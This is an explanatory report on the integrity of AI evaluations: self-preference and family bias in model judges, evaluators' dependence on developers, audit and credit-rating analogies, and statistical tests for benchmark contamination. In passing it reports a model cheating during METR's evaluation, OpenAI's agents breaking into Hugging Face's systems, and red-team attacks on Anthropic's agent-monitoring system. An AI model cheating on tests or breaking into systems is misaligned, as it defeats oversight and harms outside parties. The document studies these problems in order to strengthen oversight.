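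Yang and colleagues tested more recent models on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Two other models scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it picked a designated answer in equally matched pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a score of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

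This method depends on the two scoring models correctly identifying which answers are equally good. Three human experts agreed with the classification of 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. The baseline also doesn't fully remove the effect of a judge's style preferences. A judge that prefers and writes bulleted lists would pick its own answers more often than an arbitrary answer, even if it didn't recognize them as its own. Whether or not the judge recognizes its answers, its preference for them would distort the result for a relying party if users don't share it.

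Judge models can be told to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of these comparisons deciding the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a strong bias, but most of the bias remained.

### Related models and shared training data

Preventing models from judging their own answers doesn't remove the problem if a judge also favours other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tests for this by comparing how often different judges pick the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's support for different families would be less reliable, because a family with better models would score well without any bias. If a Gemini judge picks another Gemini model's answers 60% of the time and the other judges pick those same answers 52% of the time, the family preference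 is 8 percentage points. The study found a significant preference of this kind in every family it tested, even though no judge saw its own answers.

Judges may favour answers from their own family partly because the text is more predictable to them. The average probability that judges assigned to each token was about twice as high for answers from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%, but a significant part remained.

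*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made the same comparison on specialist material, with eight judges ranking eight answers to medical questions. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer ranked it 1.27 positions higher on average than other judges did. This average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't separate family preference from self-preference. Seven of the eight judges also favoured their own answers when given no scoring criteria, so the criteria alone can't explain self-preference.

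Han and Kim found that a judge from a competing company can favour the tested developer even more than the developer's own models do. Compared with human voters, Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's systems 10 percentage points more support, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them 10 points less, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave them 24.5 points more. If Anthropic had wanted a favourable judge for those systems, Luna would have been a better choice than any of its own models, and it would have looked more independent.

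A judge can also favour a model because the judge, or a closely related model, produced data used to train it. Researchers call this preference leakage. Suppose a small company trains its model on answers written by a GPT model and then uses that GPT model as the judge. The two models have different developers and names, and the judge never sees its own answers, but the tested model may have learned to write in the style the judge prefers.

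In Bansal and Maini's simulation of data companies, two models both wrote training answers and served as judges. Switching from one of these judges to the other changed each trained model's win rate by almost 12 points, so a company could gain substantially by choosing the judge that wrote its training data. The developer knows which model wrote that data, but people relying on the results may not.

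The data used to train the judge can have a similar effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that one judge, Skywork, did not share three other judges' bias towards longer answers, and suggests that differences in training may be the reason. It also cautions that two judges can agree with people equally often and still have different biases. A supplier could therefore train a judge on examples that reward its own models' style, and a test of overall agreement with people might not reveal the bias.

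### Why panels help less than expected

Averaging several judges is a natural remedy, and it works well if their errors are independent. If each judge's error has variance *V* and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of the average of *k* judges has variance

*V* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*.

The panel is therefore worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.4, three judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, nine are worth 2.1, and a panel of any size is worth less than 2.5. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which Han and Kim cite, found that models made strongly correlated errors when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

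In Han and Kim's data, the judges also tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons. When Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened 3.5% of the time. In Arena's analysis, voters agreed with only 60.6% of the twelve judges' unanimous verdicts.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the voters. If one person picks an answer that most people would consider worse, every competent judge will disagree with that person. When Han and Kim combined the votes on each pair of systems, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite shared only one wrong winner out of 23. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, but it makes a unanimous panel much weaker evidence than it looks.

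Panels can still help on some tasks. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment and toxicity ratings, averaging the scores of three judges that used different models, and often different prompts and scales, reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. Three judges with independent errors would reduce it by about 42%, so correlated errors seem to have reduced the benefit only slightly. When all three judges had to use the same prompt and scale, the reduction fell to 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Adding more judges brought little further benefit.

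### Rotating the judges

If all the judges cost the same, having five score every answer costs five times as much as having one. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges instead, which costs no more than using one. The evaluator shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in a repeating cycle, so the first judge scores the first answer, the second scores the second, and so on. Each judge scores an equal share of every model's answers, so the differences between the judges' average scores cancel out.

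For the same number of judge calls, *B* per question, the three ways of using a panel have these variances, leaving out the part that comes from the questions themselves:

- random judge for each answer: (*V*(answer) + *V*(judge) + *V*(residual))/(*nB*)
- all *K* judges on each answer: (*K* × *V*(answer) + *V*(residual))/(*nB*)
- rotation: (*V*(answer) + *V*(residual))/(*nB*)

Choosing judges at random gives some models more lenient judges than others. Using all the judges on each answer avoids this, but the evaluator can then grade fewer answers on the same budget. Rotating through the judges from one answer to the next avoids both problems.

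The researchers compared the methods by repeatedly sampling their MT-Bench data, with five judge calls per question, and checking whether the top model matched the full panel's choice.

| Method | Top model differed from the full panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

On MindEval, a single judge picked a different top model than the full panel in 20% of samples, while all three panel methods always picked the same one as the full panel. The top three models were within 0.14 points of each other, so small errors could change the winner.

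Rotation brings the result closer to the panel's average, but that average can be biased. If an interested party chooses the panel, it can pick judges that tend to score its model too high. In the example with models A, B and C, suppose three of the five judges add 0.4 points to B's score and the other two are accurate. Rotation gives B an average of 7.04, so B still beats A, which scores 7.0.

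## Influence through payment, access and permission to publish

A panel of judges is only as impartial as the organisation that picks it, and that organisation may rely on the tested model's developer for money, access to the model or permission to publish. People who distrust such arrangements usually argue that the developer controls something the organisation needs, that the organisation expects to lose some of it if it reports an unwelcome finding, and that it therefore tests less thoroughly, or reports more gently, than it otherwise would.

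Such dependence is a conflict of interest, which alone doesn't show that the developer influences the result.

The temptation is easiest to calculate for an evaluator that cares only about its income. Softening a finding pays when

*q* × *L* > *d* × *R*,

where *q* is the extra chance of losing the developer's business after an honest report, *L* is the value of that business, *d* is the chance that somebody discovers the softening, and *R* is what discovery would cost. Suppose the business is worth $2 million and an honest report makes losing it 20 percentage points more likely. Honesty then costs $400,000 on average. If outsiders would discover a softened report only 5% of the time, discovery has to cost more than $8 million before softening stops paying. Most evaluators presumably care about accuracy too, so the formula overstates the temptation, but it helps in comparing remedies.

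### What developers control

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The outside evaluators were few, and the same ones appeared across developers. Some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred among their funders more often than chance would explain.

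The map includes only funding that evaluators and funders disclose. It also starts from developers' own documents, so it would miss an outside evaluation that a developer commissioned but left out of its system card. It identifies conflicts of interest but does not test whether conflicted evaluators reach different results.

Evaluators funded by other sources don't depend on developers for money, but they can come to depend on those sources instead. In October 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath. A donor worried about AI might welcome alarming results as much as a developer welcomes reassuring ones.

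METR accepts donations but takes no fees for its evaluations. It says that it has not taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. In an earlier forum post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was then open to gifts from laboratory employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The post listed these gifts and free access to models as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. Developers still give METR free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so a developer in a dispute with METR could raise the cost of all this work by withdrawing them.

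METR also depends on developers for access. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire. Outside evaluators can sometimes work without such help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve done in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

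Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in established industries, and it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular answer, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

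The UK's AI Security Institute gets its budget from the government, so no developer can cut its funding, but it still depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

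Short deadlines can change a result even when the evaluator isn't afraid to report what it finds. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of test runs. An evaluator with time for 400 runs has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once, while one with time for 100 runs has a 63% chance. The type of access can also affect the result. Many evaluators have only black-box access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and white-box access adds the full internal activity and the ability to retrain the model. With deeper access, an evaluator can more easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely didn't display it.

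Developers' policies leave most of these decisions to the developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% on having third parties replicate its evaluations, because OpenAI promises outside testing only when it decides that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts". If a developer would invite less scrutiny when it wanted a good result than when it wanted a bad one, this discretion is already a form of influence, even if no evaluator softens its findings.

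### Whether an unwelcome finding has a price

The claim that evaluators face consequences for unwelcome findings is harder to support. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, but such refusals happen in private and usually have several possible explanations.

Evaluators don't always lose access after publishing critical findings. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June 2026, and OpenAI still let METR work inside its offices in July and August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, OpenAI badly needed a credible outsider at that time, so this case doesn't show how a developer would respond to a critical report when it had less need of one.

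A developer can also influence an evaluator by controlling publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An evaluator can feel pressure under these terms even if it isn't worried about future contracts, because it needs the developer's agreement to publish work it has already finished.

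METR's Lucas Sato listed the material removed from the report on GPT-5: details of a checklist that METR used for assurance, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. Developers do have legitimate secrets, and a specific list is much better than a general assurance. But readers can't compare the versions from before and after the review, and a list of deletions doesn't include anything an evaluator left out of its draft because it expected an objection.

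The power to block publication does more harm when outsiders don't know that an evaluation took place, because they can't take missing results as a sign of bad ones. Announcing each evaluation at the start, with a date for the results, would give the developer a much stronger reason not to block publication, even if the contract still allowed it.

### What happened to pollution audits in Gujarat

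The claim that dependence changes what auditors report has better evidence from outside AI. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

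- A random draw, instead of the plant, decided who audited it.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to a random 20% of the measurements and repeated them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but separate measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

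Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed system, so the reform probably did not work merely by attracting more honest people. In the formula, random assignment brought *q* close to zero and the repeated measurements raised *d*. The plants received these changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The Gujarat experiment shows that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt reporting, but its numbers do not apply to AI. Smokestack emissions have a legal limit and can be measured again the next day by someone else, whereas an evaluator judging whether a model might escape its developer's control often has no set limit or repeatable measurement. Assigning evaluators at random is also much less practical when only a few organisations can do the work. However, AI evaluators write for a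 small audience of specialists, and their donors or clients pay largely for their reputation, so *R* is probably higher for them than it was for a little-known auditor in Gujarat. METR takes no fee, so it has only access and publication at stake.

### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred in bonds expected to bring higher fees and in bonds with lower credit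 quality, where an agency had the most to gain from leniency.

The timing wasn't random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but the comparison with Moody's ratings of the same bonds rules out some other explanations, such as a general improvement in borrowers' finances.

An issuer can also get an inflated rating without corrupting anyone. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers who collect ratings from several honest agencies and publish the best. Shopping gains little when the asset is simple and the agencies mostly agree, but the published rating becomes more inflated as the asset becomes more complex and the agencies' honest errors differ more. A developer would gain in the same way by commissioning several honest evaluators and publishing the highest score, or by publishing the best of several runs. AI seems closer to the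 complex case, since organisations that test the same model often report quite different scores.

More competition between evaluators could make it easier to shop for a favorable one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. So a larger market of AI evaluators may not by itself produce more honest reports. Investors can check credit ratings against later defaults, but nobody can check a verdict about a rare catastrophe this way, so an AI evaluator that was consistently too lenient might keep its reputation for years.

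### Rules for evaluators, pooled money and assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. They require evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation and, as Dave and colleagues note, also cover recusal and pay that depends on the result. METR's staff contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so some of the people bound by the conditions helped to write them. This makes the conditions practical but perhaps undemanding. A ban on result-dependent pay prevents developers from explicitly paying for a favourable result, but it does not change *q*, because the developer still decides who gets the next contract.

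Pooled funding would come closest to the Gujarat reform. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that financial dependence undermines oversight and that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would give such a fund an administrator and a protected reserve. If a company disputed a finding, the administrator would use the reserve to pay a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work to re-examine the finding. This resembles Gujarat's repeated measurements.

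The fund's effect depends on whether it also chooses the evaluator. If it only pays the evaluator the developer selects, the developer can still choose a lenient one, and *q* hardly changes. Even a fund that assigns evaluators at random can't make a developer give them access to its systems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second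 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

These levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the independence of whoever gathers it. An auditor could reach the second level while earning most of its income from the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accountants, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body would raise both *d* and *R*. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would gain from a larger market for audits.

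*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence count as a valid outcome, which could protect evaluators with little added burden. If a developer withheld data, the evaluator would then report that instead of giving the developer a pass on the parts it had chosen to show. The paper also proposes an independent arbiter for disputes over access, so that the developer would not make the final decision.

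### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the two carried out before the recent pledges. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access some of the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

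Evaluators have a strong reason to work inside a company when the risk lies in how the company uses its own models. An evaluator that sees only a public interface can't check whether anyone reads the alerts from an internal monitor. An evaluator on site can ask the engineer who built the system about a surprising result. Confidential material can also stay in the building, which removes one of the developer's better reasons for refusing access.

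Closer access improves the evidence, but it may also strengthen the temptation. A permanent place inside a leading laboratory is worth more to an evaluator than a week with an interface, so *L* rises. If it were worth $10 million instead of $2 million, with the other numbers unchanged, discovery would have to cost a purely self-interested evaluator more than $40 million to keep it honest. The evaluator also relies on material that no other outsider can see, so readers have to take more of the evidence on trust, and *d* probably falls. People who share an office may also become friends, which no contract can prevent.

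*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Inspectors in those industries typically act for a public authority with a legal right to enter. AI evaluators currently enter by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

Charnock and colleagues propose several terms for evaluators' work with developers. Evaluators would get any information they requested unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, while the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive material. Evaluators would tell readers whether any deletion mattered to the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government. A fixed publication schedule would also help readers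 notice a missing report.

*Key Institutional Considerations* is less hopeful. It warns that treating evaluation on company terms as normal would reinforce a narrow, developer-centred idea of what evaluation is for, and it reports that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen. It says evaluators should serve hospitals, employers and others who use AI, as well as the companies that build it. The two positions are compatible if embedded teams supplement outside evaluators. It would also help if two teams from different organisations examined the same systems, since each could reveal what the other left out.

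### Who picks and pays in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no such commitment. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

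In the table, "by default" means that whoever hires an evaluator would normally pay it.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer | The developer, by default |
| California SB 813 | No evaluation; evaluators can earn a state designation | Whoever wants an evaluation | The same party, by default |
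| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Whoever wants an audit | The same party, by default |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external evaluation by companies that sign, with exceptions | The developer | The developer, by default |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Employee-like access for independent evaluators | The developer | Depends on the evaluator; METR takes no fee |
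| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Presumably the company | The company, by default |

None of these arrangements assigns evaluators at random and pays them from a common pool, as the Gujarat reform did.

Illinois goes furthest in making outside scrutiny compulsory. SB 315 requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" as an auditor, which must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. A developer can meet this requirement only if the audit fee doesn't count as financial dependence. The auditor checks compliance with the law, including the safety framework that the developer must publish. It may therefore confirm that a developer has done what it promised without establishing that the promises were adequate.

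The EU Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company is exempt if it searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so the developer keeps some control over how much the evaluator can find.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state approves up to five evaluators, and companies that pass an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a financial reason to choose the most lenient evaluator. After its pledge, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture spun out an evaluation practice. If that practice assesses Anthropic's models, Anthropic will have helped create its own evaluator.

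The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses. Evaluators would take a greater risk by softening a report, because they could lose their licence. But a developer could still choose the licensed evaluator it expected to be most lenient, unless the government also assigned the evaluators.

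## Detecting influence from scores, answers and votes

New laws and pledges mostly let developers choose their own evaluators, so people who rely on a result may want to check it without help from those who produced it. Outsiders can read the published scores and can usually question the model themselves. Sometimes they can also get a sample of votes, or the probability that the model assigns to a given text. If they have the model's answers, they can rescore them with a different judge. They can then search this data for patterns that would be unlikely without interference.

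Most of these methods start from a null hypothesis that the suspected behavior did not occur, such as "this model never trained on this test". The analyst computes a statistic from the data and then its p-value, the probability of a value at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Showing that a model trained on a test also does not establish that an interested party arranged it.

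### How many flagged results are false alarms

Suppose outside parties have influenced 5% of all evaluation results, and a test detects 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 results, the test flags 40 of the 50 influenced ones and about 48 of the 950 clean ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(influenced | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46.

A flagged result is therefore slightly more likely to be clean than influenced, but the odds depend heavily on how common influence is, which nobody knows.

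| Share of results that are influenced | Flagged results that are influenced, with 5% false alarms | The same, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |

If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the result, the 46% would rise to 93%, provided that the two tests' errors were independent. Independence is hard to achieve. For example, two tests for memorised questions may both go wrong on a question whose ending is easy to guess.

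### The order of the test items

Benchmark authors publish their items in some order, and the order usually means nothing. A model that never trained on the published file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, whereas a model that did may have memorised which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The analyst joins the items into one long text, obtains the probability that the model assigns to it, and repeats this for *m* random shuffles of the items. Then

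*p* = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffles and none more probable than the original, *p* is 1/100, or 0.01.

Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles. A second version of the test avoids this by splitting the file into groups of consecutive items and shuffling within each group. For each group, the analyst subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. If the model never trained on the file, these differences should average zero, and a standard t-test can check whether they do.

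To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with known test sets. When a set of 1,000 items appeared ten times in the training data, the second version of the test gave p-values below one in ten billion. It missed the sets that appeared only once and became reliable at around four copies.

They then applied the test to five public models and eight benchmarks, which gave 38 p-values. Three were below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The smallest was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Oren and colleagues warn that this result is only borderline significant after allowing for the number of tests.

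The null hypothesis can fail for an innocent reason if the order of the items carries information, for instance because they are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. The researchers suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. Benchmark authors could prevent it by shuffling the items before release and saying so.

The test also needs the model's probability for text the analyst chooses, which many commercial services don't provide. It would miss test items that a developer shuffled or reworded before training. A positive result is evidence that the training data contained the file in its published order, but it doesn't show that this raised the score or that anybody intended it.

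### New questions of equal difficulty

Another approach requires only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. The analyst writes a new test that matches the public one and compares the model's accuracy on the two. The null hypothesis is that the model's expected accuracy is the same on both tests, and the statistic is the difference between its observed accuracies.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic problems. People at work for Scale AI wrote the new problems without help from language models, and 1,205 survived the checks to become GSM1k. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the researchers tested that in several ways:

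- Nineteen people tried to spot the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes.
- Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. For a model that solves 80% of each set, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 3 percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the largest drops. Accuracy fell at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families, which is better evidence than a drop in any single model. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the old problems, as expected if they had partly memorised them.

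The GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. This doesn't prove that their training data was clean. Zhang and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that strong models can solve new arithmetic problems even if they trained on the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

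Whoever writes the new questions can also influence the comparison, since slightly harder questions would make an uncontaminated model look contaminated. Comparing models of similar strength gives some protection, because harder questions should lower all their scores. The method also works only until the new questions become public, because developers can then train on them too. Scale AI promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

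### Watermarks in the questions

A benchmark's author can make later contamination detectable by hiding a statistical pattern in the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rephrases every question before release. For each new token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the software makes green tokens more likely. One rephrased question reads "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" and 73% of its tokens are green, but a reader without the key would not notice the pattern.

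The analyst checks a model by feeding it the rephrased questions and recording the token it predicts at each position. If the watermark had no effect on the model, half of its predictions should be green, so the number of green predictions follows a binomial distribution. If 53% are green, the p-value is about 0.03 for 1,000 predictions, which is weak evidence, and about 10⁻³⁹ for 47,000.

The researchers trained models with a billion parameters and deliberately included the watermarked benchmarks in the training data. ARC-Challenge is a harder companion to ARC-Easy and has about half as much text to test.

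| Times the benchmark appeared in training | Gain on ARC-Easy | p-value | Gain on ARC-Challenge | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0.5 | 0 points | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.3 points | 0.001 | 3.1 points | 0.06 |
| 8 | 9.5 points | 0.000003 | 9.9 points | 0.00003 |

Detection thus improves as score inflation grows, which is what a relying party would want. However, Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean. If 5% of models are contaminated and a test catches 80% of them while flagging one clean model in 1,000, a flagged model still has a 2.3% chance of being clean.

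Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use watermarks differently. The author makes several rephrased copies of each question with different keys, publishes one copy at random and keeps the others secret. The null hypothesis is that the model finds the public and secret copies equally predictable on average. For each question, the analyst takes the difference *d* between the model's perplexity on the public copy and its average perplexity on the secret ones, where perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. The statistic is

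*t* = mean(*d*) / (standard deviation of *d* / √*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions. A strongly negative value suggests that the model trained on the public copy.

Language models tend to find machine-written text more predictable than human writing, so comparing an original question with a rephrased one could produce a difference even without contamination. Comparing rephrased copies with each other avoids this problem. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the test detected four benchmarks that each appeared only once in the training data, with p-values below 0.001, and produced no false positives on uncontaminated models.

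Both watermark methods need access to the model's token probabilities or predictions, and neither works on a benchmark that was published without a watermark. Sander and colleagues designed theirs mainly to detect accidental contamination and acknowledge that deliberate rephrasing could weaken the signal.

### Current models and reworded questions

Contamination tests are less reliable on current reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten methods in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that many did little better than chance after the models were trained further.

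A popular test for memorised benchmark questions, usable on models that return only text, gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test wrongly flags a problem as memorised. It tested seven open models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, including 30 from 2026 that none of the models could have trained on. When shown the first 80% of the words, the models completed 6.2% of these 30 problems exactly. Many of the problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. If models had memorised 5% of a benchmark's problems and the test caught 80% of those, that false-alarm rate would mean that only 40% of flagged problems were memorised. When the models saw 60% or less of the words, exact matches produced no false alarms.

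The test also appears to miss contamination that a model inherits. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word. A model that DeepSeek built on top of it completed only 2.6%. Anand suggests that the second model may have kept the benefit of the contamination while losing the exact wording, though his data can't confirm this.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tests closed models another way, by suppressing the written reasoning and asking for the final answer straight away. It reports signs of contamination in some of OpenAI's models on two mathematics benchmarks, but a baseline result for GPT-5.1. This result could mean that GPT-5.1 is uncontaminated or that the method doesn't work on it.

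Reworded questions cause the most trouble. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a large sample of the published training data for the model Olmo 3, looking for passages that differ in wording from a test item but teach its solution. They found at least one for every programming exercise in MBPP and for 76% of the programming-contest problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these passages.

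They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. When reworded items made up a realistic share of the training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the items left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points. Little of the improvement carried over to related benchmarks, although the comparison benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it.

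This weakens any test that compares old questions with new ones in the same style. A model trained on reworded GSM8K problems might do equally well on GSM1k, leaving no gap even though both scores were inflated. The same could happen with FrontierMath's holdout. But the effect varies. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied items and 9 on the others, so a comparison would have revealed part of the inflation.

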